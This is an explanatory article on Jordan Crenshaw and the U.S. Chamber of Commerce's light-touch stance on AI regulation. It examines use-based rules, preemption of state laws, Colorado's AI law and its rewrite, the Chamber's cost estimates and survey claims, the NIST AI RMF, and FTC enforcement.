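# Jordan Crenshaw's light-touch approach to AI governance

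## Who is Jordan Crenshaw, and what has he argued about AI rules?

Jordan Crenshaw is an American lawyer and senior vice president of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the technology policy arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. He speaks for the Chamber on technology issues, including the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Since at least 2022, he has made much the same argument to Congress and federal agencies that government should target harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself, start with existing laws, and be slow to write new ones. People in Washington usually call this a "light-touch" approach.

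### The job and the members behind it

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a private membership organization, not a government body. In the standard description of itself at the end of *U.S. Chamber Endorses Candidate Robert Smullen for New York’s Twenty-First Congressional District* (2026), a campaign announcement, the Chamber says its members range from small businesses and local chambers of commerce to industry associations and large corporations, and that they count on it "to be their voice in Washington". These members include firms that build AI and many more that only buy it, and both groups would generally rather learn one national set of rules than fifty state ones.

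Crenshaw was vice president of C_TEC when he testified before a House subcommittee in September 2022, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). He was senior vice president by December 2024, and his official biography, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Jordan Crenshaw*, still gave that title in July 2026. According to the biography, he runs the policy team day to day and manages a privacy working group of nearly 300 companies and trade associations, which drafts model legislation. Before joining the Chamber, he practiced law, partly on consumer privacy, and worked for the Virginia attorney general's office and the National Right to Work Defense Foundation, which litigates against compulsory union membership. His privacy background matters because several of his arguments about AI began as arguments about data.

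Crenshaw's statements show what he says publicly as an advocate for his employer, the Chamber. When he writes "we believe", he means the Chamber, and some of his most characteristic sentences were Chamber text before he delivered them. For example, "AI is a tool and does not exist in a legal vacuum" comes from a set of principles that the Chamber issued in 2019. Crenshaw repeated it word for word to Congress in 2022. *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw*, given in early 2023 to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, uses it again almost unchanged. He may well believe all of it, but the documents don't show whether he does, and readers don't need to know that to understand what organized business asks of lawmakers.

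### Four principles and their vocabulary

His position comes down to four principles:

- Government should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the technology.
- It should apply existing law first and write new law only to fill a gap.
- It should prefer voluntary standards, which can change as fast as the technology does.
- It should hold back where rules would cost the United States its lead over China.

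Crenshaw wants AI regulation to be both use-based and risk-based. *Use-based regulation* applies to the job an AI system does, such as screening job applicants, and not to building the system. *Risk-based regulation* grows stricter as harm becomes more likely or more severe. A rule can be one without being the other. For example, a law that put heavier duties on larger models because they are thought to be more dangerous would be risk-based but not use-based. He and the Chamber also ask for *technology-neutral* law, which treats the same conduct the same way whether a person, a spreadsheet or an AI model carries it out, and for a *sector-specific* approach, in which the regulator that already oversees hospitals or lenders also oversees their AI.

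A *developer* builds an AI model, and a *deployer* uses it on customers, workers or the public. One company can be both. Use-based rules tend to apply to the deployer because the deployer chooses how the model is used. They don't regulate a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, merely because it is powerful.

Crenshaw cites the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) more than any other voluntary standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with no power to regulate, wrote it as guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI.

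*Preemption* occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Congress can replace the state laws with a national standard, or it can remove them and set no standard for a while. This distinction becomes important from 2025 on. Preemption would end what Crenshaw usually calls a *patchwork* of differing state laws, all of which a nationwide business must obey.

### From the 2019 principles to "premature"

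The Chamber held most of these positions before Crenshaw began speaking for it on AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), published that September when Tim Day led C_TEC, set out ten principles drafted with more than 50 member companies. Under these principles, high-risk uses should face more scrutiny than low-risk ones. Accountability mechanisms should be voluntary and led by industry, and should address concrete harms to individuals that have an empirical link to AI. Lawmakers should weigh any regulation against the benefits it would forfeit, and governments should avoid a "patchwork of AI policies at the subnational level".

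The 2019 text includes three of Crenshaw's four principles and the noun he favors. It doesn't mention China, and it describes AI research as a global ecosystem in which companies and universities work across borders.

Three years later, Crenshaw (2022) raised the rivalry near the start of *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw*, telling the House Subcommittee on Research and Technology that America was in a race with countries like China. The hearing took place on September 29, 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and dealt mostly with bias, trust and the AI RMF, which NIST had not yet finished. Representative Jerry McNerney asked him whether the Chamber would support a United States law regulating AI. Crenshaw answered that, given the state of the technology, it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation". He wanted the NIST process to "work itself out first", and he noted that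 the Chamber's own AI commission was still working on the question. The only regulation he asked for was a national privacy standard.

When Crenshaw wrote his testimony, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, was asking whether it should make economy-wide rules on automated decision systems. He wanted it to wait until NIST had finished its work and Congress had acted. He also asked for oversight to close "current legal gaps", and pointed to the American COMPETE Act, which required a survey of the AI rules and standards that agencies and industry bodies already had.

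Crenshaw also discussed preemption in his 2022 testimony, but for privacy. He criticized a leading bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, partly because it would preempt only what it covered. On AI, he went no further than the 2019 text, which said governments "should avoid" a patchwork, and he did not ask Congress to forbid one.

### The 2023 commission

The Chamber had set up its Commission on AI Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation earlier in 2022. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson, co-chaired it, and its members came from industry, academia and civil society. By Crenshaw's count, it heard 87 expert witnesses at five field hearings in Austin, Silicon Valley, Cleveland, London and Washington. Not all of them were sympathetic to the industry. In his testimony, Crenshaw quoted Doug Bloch of the Teamsters union, who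 thought talk of robots taking jobs was overblown and worried more that "the robots will come and supervise" the workers he represented.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence Commission 2023* (2023), the commission reported on March 9 that a "failure to regulate AI will harm the economy" and could also diminish individual rights. It wanted policy leaders to develop "thoughtful laws and rules". Insurance Journal described this as "a departure from the business lobbying group's typical anti-regulatory stance", but noted that the Chamber had left room for broad exceptions.

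The same day's press release, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber’s AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI* (2023), qualified the finding, saying that failure to "smartly" regulate would do the damage. The commission's five "pillars" of regulation also point mostly toward restraint. Under *efficiency*, policymakers first check which existing laws apply, enforce them, and then fill the gaps. *Collegiality* means that federal agencies coordinate and share expertise. *Neutrality* means that laws address AI's applications and outcomes, with new AI laws "only as necessary". *Flexibility* means preferring soft law (non-binding guidance and self-regulation) to statutes that may age quickly. Where gaps remain, *proportionality* means that lawmakers should try to fill them with risk-based rules.

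Read in that order, the pillars make new binding law a last resort. They still allow for it, though, and the commissioners wrote that "the time to address these issues is now". Six months earlier, Crenshaw had called regulation premature. Although he had objected only to prescriptive regulation, the commissioners' position is still noticeably different.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Commission Report* (2023) is not Crenshaw's own work. The commission was asked to give independent, bipartisan advice, and David Hirschmann, then C_TEC's president and chief executive, signed the center's message in the report. Crenshaw's documented role was to present the AI commission's work to Congress and to the employment commission. Still, the Chamber has continued to treat the report as its roadmap, and Crenshaw's later statements use its terms.

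### From waiting for NIST to stopping the states

On December 17, 2024, a bipartisan House task force on AI led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu published its report. In a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), Crenshaw said the findings "closely align with the Chamber's call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach". He again asked for a preemptive national privacy law, but he did not ask in the statement for state laws on AI to be overridden.

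On May 8, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, spoke on AI regulation at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on "winning the AI race". "Senator Cruz is right", Crenshaw said in a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025). He called for "freedom and innovation, not heavy-handed regulation", compared AI with the early internet, and wanted a national policy "rather than a patchwork of state regulations".

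Within a month the Chamber was backing a much more specific measure, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws that House Republicans had put into a budget bill. Michael Richards, Crenshaw's colleague at C_TEC, defended the moratorium in an article, arguing that states and localities had introduced over a thousand AI bills in less than half a year and that Congress needed time to write a federal framework (Richards, 2025). A business coalition made the same case to Senate leaders in a letter published by the Chamber on June 9 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). The coalition added that even people in states without AI laws would lose out, because companies would build one national product that complied with other states' laws.

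That last argument doesn't quite fit the word "patchwork". If companies build a single product to the strictest state's rules, the country has a uniform standard of a sort, and the objection is that the wrong legislature set it. The objection to a patchwork is the cost and confusion of building different products for different states. Both problems can occur, in different industries, but a weak federal law would solve the first, while any sufficiently uniform federal law would solve the second.

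The moratorium would have preempted state AI laws without replacing them, since Congress had no general AI statute ready. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. When the idea came back that November, Representative Doris Matsui of California and colleagues reminded congressional leaders of the vote in a letter (Matsui, 2025).

In July 2025, Crenshaw again described the rules he favors, in a public conversation at a conference on AI and the regulatory process. The Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation* (2025), a summary from George Washington University, reports an emphasis on "harm-based, technology-neutral" rules and a warning against regulating state by state. On December 11, he welcomed President Trump's executive order on state AI laws. In a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), he said that the Chamber "commends" the president but that it was "also essential" for Congress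 to make a national policy permanent. A president can withdraw an executive order, so a business planning years ahead would want a statute.

Crenshaw's main request changed between 2022 and 2025. In 2022 he wanted the FTC to hold back because NIST had not finished its AI RMF. That reason expired when NIST published the framework in January 2023, but he did not then call for the binding federal rules he had described as premature. He turned his attention to the states, and his wording changed from "should avoid" to "must". The most likely explanation is that the threat to his members had moved, since Congress was passing little and the states were introducing hundreds of bills. This is an inference from the dates, though his own statements give the state bills as the reason.

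### The 2026 agenda

In his March 16, 2026, article on the Chamber's Technology Leadership Summit, Crenshaw (2026) wrote that one question "eclipsed the rest": how to give small businesses certainty while contradictory state laws on AI and privacy "sow confusion and dysfunction". On this point he quoted Chip Yager, an executive at Zebra Technologies, which is not a small business. Four days later the White House released a national AI framework. The Chamber's welcome, published as *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), came from Neil Bradley, its chief policy officer.

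Crenshaw made this argument most bluntly in the list of 2026 technology priorities that he signed. He wrote that Congress must pass legislation that "prevents states from doing Congress's job". He named Colorado and California as the states that had begun the patchwork of state rules, and included an estimate of the output and jobs lost to it.

On privacy, Crenshaw treats Colorado as a model, along with Virginia, Texas and other states. He wants the national privacy law to follow their approach, which lets people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of certain automated profiling. He would leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general and bar private lawsuits. So he doesn't object to state lawmaking as such. He accepts states acting first if business can live with the rules they write and Congress then makes those rules the single national standard. He doesn't point to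 a state AI law of that kind.

The Chamber's clearest account of what it wants in a federal AI law is in Marty Durbin's testimony, not Crenshaw's. Durbin (2026), in *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, told a House subcommittee on June 30 that policymakers should use existing law before proposing new regulation, and save targeted safeguards for high-impact uses where current law offers no remedy. He said Congress got this right with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to distribute intimate deepfake images of people without their consent. He cited the 2023 commission as the Chamber's roadmap. Nearly all of Durbin's argument would have fit in Crenshaw's 2022 testimony.

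In the second half of 2026, the Chamber took its case to lawmakers mainly through small businesses. It held a roundtable with Representative Sam Liccardo, announced in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber, San Jose Chamber Host Representative Liccardo for Roundtable*, 2026). In the fall, it brought members of its Small Business Council to Congress to argue that AI must stay accessible (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill*, 2026). No statement by Crenshaw from those months has surfaced that revises his position, nor has any announcement of a new post. His list of priorities mentions a Chamber "Technology and Innovation Policy Center", which could be a new name for C_TEC or a separate unit, but his byline on the same page still reads C_TEC.

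## Why does he want to regulate uses of AI and rely on existing law?

### Hiring people and assigning rides

Crenshaw wants to regulate uses of AI because the same technology can do serious harm in one use and very little in another. The Regulatory Studies Center's summary of the July 2025 conversation gives his clearest example. If an employer lets an algorithm alone decide whom to hire, and the algorithm relies on biased data or crude keyword matching, a qualified applicant can miss out on a job. Crenshaw thinks it makes sense to limit that use. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber use an algorithm to assign drivers to riders. That does little harm, and if a law banned it, the companies would have to pay people to dispatch every car.

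Hiring software and ride-dispatch software both affect people's work, so a law that treated all AI in employment as high-risk could cover both. Crenshaw would instead weigh the costs and benefits of each use. His example is a bit lopsided, though, because he compares a limit on hiring software with a ban on dispatch software. A limit on dispatch software might impose little burden. For example, a driver who stops getting rides could have the right to ask a person to check why. Legislators also can't assess every product, so they write categories, and any category broad enough to be useful will include some harmless uses.

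### Existing law first

When a use of AI causes harm, Crenshaw would turn first to existing laws on fraud, discrimination and child protection. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a free-market research group, likewise argued to the White House science office that technology-neutral statutes already address most harms from AI.

Crenshaw would add new law only where existing law leaves a real gap, and his usual example is deepfakes. In a November 2025 article, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) asked policymakers to keep passing "targeted laws like the TAKE IT DOWN Act". Older laws on sharing intimate photographs left a gap because legislators had written many of them with genuine photographs in mind, and a fake one might not have counted.

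The main objection to this approach is that people often can't tell that an algorithm has harmed them. A rejected applicant who gets a form email doesn't know whether software ranked her, what data it used, or whether it marked down other people like her. Even if the discrimination law is good, she has little reason to complain to an agency and little evidence to show a lawyer.

The best reply is that the applicant needs disclosure, not a new system of AI regulation. Congress dealt with a similar problem in credit in 1970. Borrowers rarely knew what a credit bureau had told a lender, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act gave them notice when a report counted against them and a way to dispute errors. With similar notice about AI, the applicant could use existing laws. This fits Crenshaw's order of remedies, since the lack of notice is a gap in existing law. But anyone who makes this reply has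 to support disclosure that people can use.

### The Colorado test

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, is a hard test for Crenshaw because it regulated AI largely by use. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing, loans, medical care and similar services, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law applied to software that screens résumés but not to software that recommends movies, according to Young, McKennie and Hereford's *Unintended Costs* (2025), a critical study for Colorado's Common Sense Institute. BSA, a software industry group, praised the legislators for "focusing on high-risk uses of AI".

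Developers had to document their systems' intended uses, training data, testing and risks for the businesses that bought them. Deployers had to do more:

- run a risk management program and assess each system's impact at least once a year;
- tell people when AI was involved in a consequential decision about them;
- explain decisions that went against people, and let them correct their data and appeal to a human;
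- report any algorithmic discrimination they found to the attorney general within 90 days.

Violations could cost up to $20,000 each, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2024). A deployer could show reasonable care by running a program consistent with the AI RMF, the voluntary standard Crenshaw recommends.

Crenshaw and Richards objected that the law set "highly subjective compliance requirements" about alleged algorithmic discrimination against "forms of political expression". But the bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), didn't name political expression. It defined algorithmic discrimination by traits such as age, race, religion, sex and disability, plus any other class that state law protects.

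The complaint about subjectivity is stronger, and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues it better in *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers*. The law gave no guidance on how much AI had to contribute to a decision for the law to apply, so a filter that removed incomplete job applications might have made an employer liable. It also used a "disparate impact" standard, under which unequal results can be enough to prove discrimination, while plaintiffs in most Colorado discrimination cases must prove intent. If that is right, Colorado held AI to a stricter rule than human managers, which is not technology-neutral. But software has no intentions to prove, so the ordinary rule may be too lenient on biased systems.

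The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original was due to start on June 30 (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026). The new law drops the mandatory risk programs and impact assessments. Deployers must still tell people that they use automated decision-making, and must explain its role when a decision goes against someone. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, and individuals get no new right to sue.

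The replacement is broader in some ways. It covers banks and many health care organizations that the old law exempted, and it applies when an automated result is more than a minimal factor in a decision. The old law also looked at outcomes, so PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) overstates the change when it describes a shift from the technology itself to real-world outcomes. The bigger change was from internal paperwork to notice, and Goodwin compares the result to the 1970 credit law. This brought Colorado close to the approach recommended in the best defense of Crenshaw's position.

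Crenshaw still wanted less regulation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), he asked Colorado's attorney general on October 26 for at least twelve months between the final rules and the compliance deadline, and for an analysis of what the rules would cost businesses. Companies in banking, technology and other industries also pressed for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

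One of Crenshaw's objections, that the draft rules confuse correlation with causation, is persuasive. If a decision-maker reviewed an automated result and reached the same outcome, the state would presume that the result had influenced the decision, though the company could try to prove otherwise. A careful reviewer who studies the file herself will often agree with an accurate tool, and the rule would presume that she had followed it.

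His requests on disclosure are harder to defend. He wants companies to list categories of data sources, such as public records, instead of naming each source, and to keep the final score or ranking to themselves. He says that tracing every source may be impossible and that people could use scores to work out how a fraud model operates. If someone asks a company for data it doesn't hold, he would have the company identify only its direct supplier. So if a mistake in a person's data began further up the chain, she would have to trace it herself, one supplier at a time, without knowing what score it had produced.

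### What the cost estimates assume

Crenshaw also opposed the 2024 law because of its projected cost. His figures originate with Young and colleagues, who assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They did not measure the cost of compliance. Using software from the company REMI that models how a change in one industry affects the rest of an economy, they estimated that Colorado would have about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030 and nearly $7 billion less output. The estimated loss in GDP was smaller, a little over $4 billion, because output includes sales between businesses.

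They called the 1% figure conservative and chose it partly because they had so little data. They also tried a narrower calculation for human resources, starting from what companies spend on technology in that department and assuming a 10% increase. That came to 1,480 jobs in 2030.

Crenshaw and Richards reported two national estimates that the Chamber made with a REMI model. In one, rules like Colorado's would slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%, resulting in 92,000 fewer jobs. They didn't explain the 0.17%. It has the same digits as the 17% drop in venture capital deals that Young and colleagues took from a study of Europe's data protection law, but it is a hundred times smaller.

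For the other, they wrote that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity". Young and colleagues had taken that number from a Florida think tank, the James Madison Institute. They called it an assumption and explained that it meant productivity growth that would not happen, not a fall from today's level.

The percentages below compare the national results with an American economy of about $30 trillion and 160 million payroll jobs.

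| Estimate | Assumption | Loss | Share of U.S. total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Young and colleagues | Production costs rise 1% in six industries | About 40,000 jobs; over $4 billion of GDP | Not a national figure |
| Nation, Crenshaw and Richards | Small businesses' AI investment slows by 0.17% | 92,000 jobs | 0.06% of jobs |
| Nation, Crenshaw and Richards | Productivity is 1% lower | Up to 713,000 jobs; $53.7 billion of GDP | 0.45% of jobs; 0.18% of GDP |
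| Nation, Crenshaw's 2026 priorities | None given | "A quarter million jobs"; over $50 billion of GDP | 0.16% of jobs; about 0.17% of GDP |

Even the worst case is small next to the whole economy, though 713,000 jobs would matter a great deal to the people who lost them. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. The James Madison Institute's *Center for Technology and Innovation* puts the loss for Florida alone at $38 billion, while the Chamber used the same 1% assumption and got $53.7 billion for the entire country. The two calculations may cover different periods or apply the 1% differently, but they can't both be straightforward measures of the same thing. The "quarter million jobs" in Crenshaw's priorities matches neither of the 2025 job figures, although the GDP loss beside it seems to be the one from the productivity estimate.

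A bigger problem is that these estimates are almost entirely of costs. Young and colleagues say the estimates generally leave out effects on consumers, so if the law had stopped some unfair rejections for jobs or loans, that benefit wouldn't appear. Crenshaw's own test for the ride-hailing algorithm was to compare costs with benefits, and these estimates aren't enough to make that comparison for Colorado.

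No independent economist seems to have published a review of the Chamber's national figures. The closest thing is Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which examined a different trade group's claim that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. It noted that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The Chamber's figures also rest on its own assumptions. Such numbers still get repeated. The Colorado Sun's opinion column *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cited a risk to 30,000 jobs, which matches Young and colleagues' most pessimistic result for the technology sector. Their lowest estimate for the sector was 328 jobs.

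### What small businesses told the Chamber

Crenshaw's other evidence comes from a survey that C_TEC ran with the firm Teneo Research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025) describes an online survey of 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees, carried out from June 6 to 26, 2025. The methodology section gives no margin of error and doesn't mention weighting, the usual way to make a sample resemble the whole population. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) gave both for a smaller poll of 750 owners the next year.

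Crenshaw and Richards wrote that 65% of small businesses worry about rising costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. Teneo had asked owners whether they agreed that complying with different states' laws "on privacy, AI, and technology" would expose them to higher costs. Owners worried only about privacy law would also have agreed. The statement was also easy to agree with because it mentioned costs and no benefits.

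They also wrote that under rules like those in Colorado and California, one-third of owners would scale down their use of AI and "another fifth" would be less likely to use it at all. In the survey, however, the third (33%) said that their use of AI would get more expensive, not that they would scale it down. The survey also found that 29% would use fewer types of AI platforms, 28% would use AI for fewer tasks, and 21% would be less likely to use it. Owners could choose several answers, so the fifth may not be a separate group. The survey does support the more modest claim that a sizable minority of owners expected to cut back.

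Crenshaw often cites hiring, too. At the August 2026 roundtable, he said that over 80% of the California small businesses using AI had added workers in the previous year, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. But growing businesses may be more likely to buy new software. In the 2025 survey, 77% of the firms that used one technology or none had increased their sales, compared with 82% of those that used six or more.

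The 2026 edition, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026), has a more useful result because it concerns the effect of AI itself. 47% of small businesses said AI was creating jobs at their firms and 6% reported cuts, according to the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Hosted Small Business AI Forum* (2026). These figures are owners' impressions of AI's value, and they don't show how a notice requirement would affect that value.

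### Which state laws should survive?

Crenshaw would keep some state laws that affect AI. He and Richards wrote that states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws. The 2025 survey report takes a similar approach, in which Congress would preempt "comprehensive" state AI laws while state attorneys general would still enforce technology-neutral laws against specific harms. Privacy is an awkward case, because Crenshaw also wants a national privacy law that would replace the states' own. Presumably he means that states should enforce their privacy laws until Congress acts.

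The best argument for preemption is that complying with each new law has fixed costs. A lawyer's advice on a new statute costs roughly the same for a firm of ten people as for a firm of a thousand, so fifty statutes would burden the smallest firms most. Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of California's new automated-decision, privacy and cybersecurity rules at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in the state, and gave the hypothetical example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand across state lines. But those rules rest on California's privacy law, which would apply to few coffee shops because it mostly covers companies with more than about $26 million in annual revenue or large amounts of personal data.

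The Chamber also points to the number of state AI bills, which overstates the burden because businesses don't have to comply with bills that fail. By the count that Broadband Breakfast cites, states enacted 131 of the 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, which is still a lot of law.

Colorado's experience supports the other side. The state passed an ambitious law, heard the complaints and rewrote it before anyone had to comply. New Mexico and Virginia considered similar proposals and rejected them, as Crenshaw and Richards noted. A mistake in a federal law would apply everywhere, and Congress is slow to fix its mistakes. Preempting state laws without setting a federal standard would also take away the notice that a rejected applicant needs to use existing law.

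In July 2025, Crenshaw suggested that states could keep their rules and exempt small businesses, an alternative that gets less attention. This would deal directly with the harm he talks about most, and SB 24-205 already had some exceptions of this kind. One drawback is that a person turned down by a small employer is no better off than one turned down by a large one. An exemption also wouldn't shield small firms completely, because 63% of the small businesses using AI in the Chamber's survey relied mostly or entirely on tools from other companies, which could pass on their own compliance costs. But if small businesses are the main concern, an exemption is a much smaller step than overriding the states. It would do nothing for the Chamber's large members, which may be why Crenshaw later asked for preemption instead.

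By December 2026, preemption was losing support in Congress. In his December 2025 order, President Trump had told the Justice Department to form a group that would fight state laws on AI in court. The order also made states ineligible for part of their federal broadband funding if their AI laws were "onerous". In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Connecticut still passed a broad AI law.

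The House bill closest to the industry's goal was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would have barred states from putting certain new duties on developers of the largest models. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. Even the original version would probably have left a law like Colorado's in place, because it dealt with developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Democrats will hold the House majority in the new Congress. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that Colorado's replacement law and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed nothing that would displace them.

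## Can voluntary standards do the work he gives them?

Existing law mostly deals with harm after it happens. To prevent harm, Crenshaw relies heavily on voluntary standards, especially the AI RMF. They are useful to companies that already want to be careful, but it is less clear that they change what other companies do.

### How the AI RMF works

Congress told NIST to write the framework in a 2020 law, and version 1.0 came out in January 2023. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), it is meant for organizations of any size in any industry. It describes what makes AI trustworthy, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, and divides the work of managing risk into four functions. A retailer that wants software to rank job applicants might use them like this:

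- *Govern* means deciding who is responsible for AI and what rules they follow. The retailer puts a manager in charge of the software and gives her the power to switch it off.
- *Map* means working out what the system is for and whom it could hurt. She learns that the vendor trained it on the résumés of past hires, who were mostly men.
- *Measure* means testing for the risks. She runs old applications through the software and finds that it recommends 30% of the men but only 18% of the women, though their qualifications are similar.
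- *Manage* means acting on the results. The retailer has the vendor retrain the software, and she tests it again before anyone relies on it.

Something similar has happened in practice. *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh* (2022) describes a system trained mainly on men's résumés that gave lower priority to résumés containing the word "Women's". Singh runs Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, and she testified alongside Crenshaw in September 2022.

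NIST also publishes a *Playbook*, an online companion that suggests practical steps for each function. Companies can take as many or as few of the steps as they like. NIST doesn't say in either document how large a gap between men and women is too large.

In his written testimony for the same hearing, Crenshaw said the framework would help companies with "assessing the risk with which they are comfortable". But the applicants bear much of the risk here, and the retailer may be comfortable with more of it than they would be. NIST does ask companies to consider harm to individuals and society as well as to themselves. Discrimination law sets some limits, but within them the company decides how much risk to accept.

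NIST has added to the framework since 2023 without replacing it. In July 2024 it published a profile, or supplement, on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In spring 2026 it held online working sessions on NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, which applies its cybersecurity guidance to AI. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

The main document is due for revision because the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it, not because the technology has changed. In August 2026, version 1.0 was still current, and NIST said a revision was in progress. The retailer would want to know whether the new version keeps the material on harmful bias.

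### Why Crenshaw prefers voluntary standards

Crenshaw argued in 2022 that AI was changing too quickly for new regulation to be the automatic answer, and that voluntary tools could adapt. The history of NIST's framework since then only partly supports this. NIST can add a profile without reopening the whole document, which is an advantage, but a voluntary process can also be slow. NIST published version 1.0 two months after the release of ChatGPT and took another 18 months to add the generative AI profile. Colorado passed an AI law and replaced it in about two years, while the core of the voluntary framework stayed the same.

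He also valued how NIST wrote the framework. By the time of the hearing, it had held two workshops, planned a third and given the public three chances to comment in writing. Crenshaw said the comments came from "everyone from civil society all the way to industry and developers", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He thought this built trust and "buy-in". Companies are plausibly more willing to follow advice they helped to write, but they are also unlikely to write advice that would stop them from doing something profitable.

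Representative Frank Lucas asked Crenshaw whether companies would adopt the framework widely or need incentives. Crenshaw called it promising and expected companies to support it, but he didn't propose an incentive. He recognized that smaller businesses often lack the time to look for such guidance, and asked the government to bring it to them.

Crenshaw's best argument is that companies are already "very risk-averse" about legal liability. A retailer that fears a discrimination suit has a good reason to test its hiring software, and the AI RMF gives it a way to start. But the voluntary standard then depends on binding law and on applicants being able to find out that software rejected them. When Colorado dropped its mandatory risk programs, it also removed much of the legal reason for companies there to follow the AI RMF.

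Crenshaw compared the AI RMF to the voluntary safety self-assessments of self-driving car developers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, invites these companies to explain publicly how they deal with safety risks. More than two dozen had done so by September 2022. Crenshaw said the assessments provided "significant transparency" without compromising safety and noted that existing regulation complemented them.

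That last qualification matters because developers choose what to put in a self-assessment, and NHTSA doesn't approve it. In 2021, NHTSA separately ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. When the robotaxi company Cruise left important details of a 2023 crash out of its reports, it had to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could demand the money because the reports were mandatory. Cruise would not have violated that order by leaving the same details out of a self-assessment.

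Crenshaw's objections to FTC rules on algorithms went beyond timing. Three weeks before the hearing, he told an FTC forum that only Congress, with the president's assent, could set economy-wide policy on algorithms, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Testimony at FTC Data Privacy Open Forum* (2022). He warned that FTC rules would run into the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's rules if they have major economic effects. He justified waiting to the House by saying that NIST's work would provide a solid technical record. But that record couldn't give the FTC new powers, so Crenshaw could still object to FTC rules once NIST's framework was done.

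### How much "teeth" does a promise have?

Voluntary standards can have some legal force. Crenshaw told the subcommittee that if companies say they follow a guideline "and then they're found not to be, there is some teeth there", because agencies can enforce it. The main law for this is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. So if the retailer's vendor advertises that it tests for bias under the AI RMF but never runs the tests, the FTC can take action.

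But a vendor that makes no promises about testing or the AI RMF can skip the tests without deceiving anyone. Even a vendor that claims to be "guided by" the framework is fairly safe from a deception claim, since the framework has no required steps. The FTC also can't usually fine a company for a first deception. It typically gets an order against the company and can seek fines if the company violates it.

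A cautious lawyer might therefore tell the vendor to promise as little as possible. This is a problem for Crenshaw, because the specific public promises that make a voluntary standard useful to customers also create the most legal risk.

Section 5's ban on unfair practices fills part of the gap because it doesn't depend on a promise. But it requires substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, took a narrow view of the ban two years ago in the case of Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, Ferguson objected to penalizing a developer for making a general-purpose tool that other people could misuse. By October 2026, however, the FTC was warning companies that they are responsible for what their own AI agents do.

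The FTC may also hold companies to promises they don't think they made. In July 2026, it proposed a policy under which developers likely deceive consumers if they steer a model's answers toward goals that users don't expect. It reasons that companies market AI as helpful, so people expect the most accurate answers possible. In *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026), Keith Fentonmiller objected that the FTC hadn't identified any deceived consumers.

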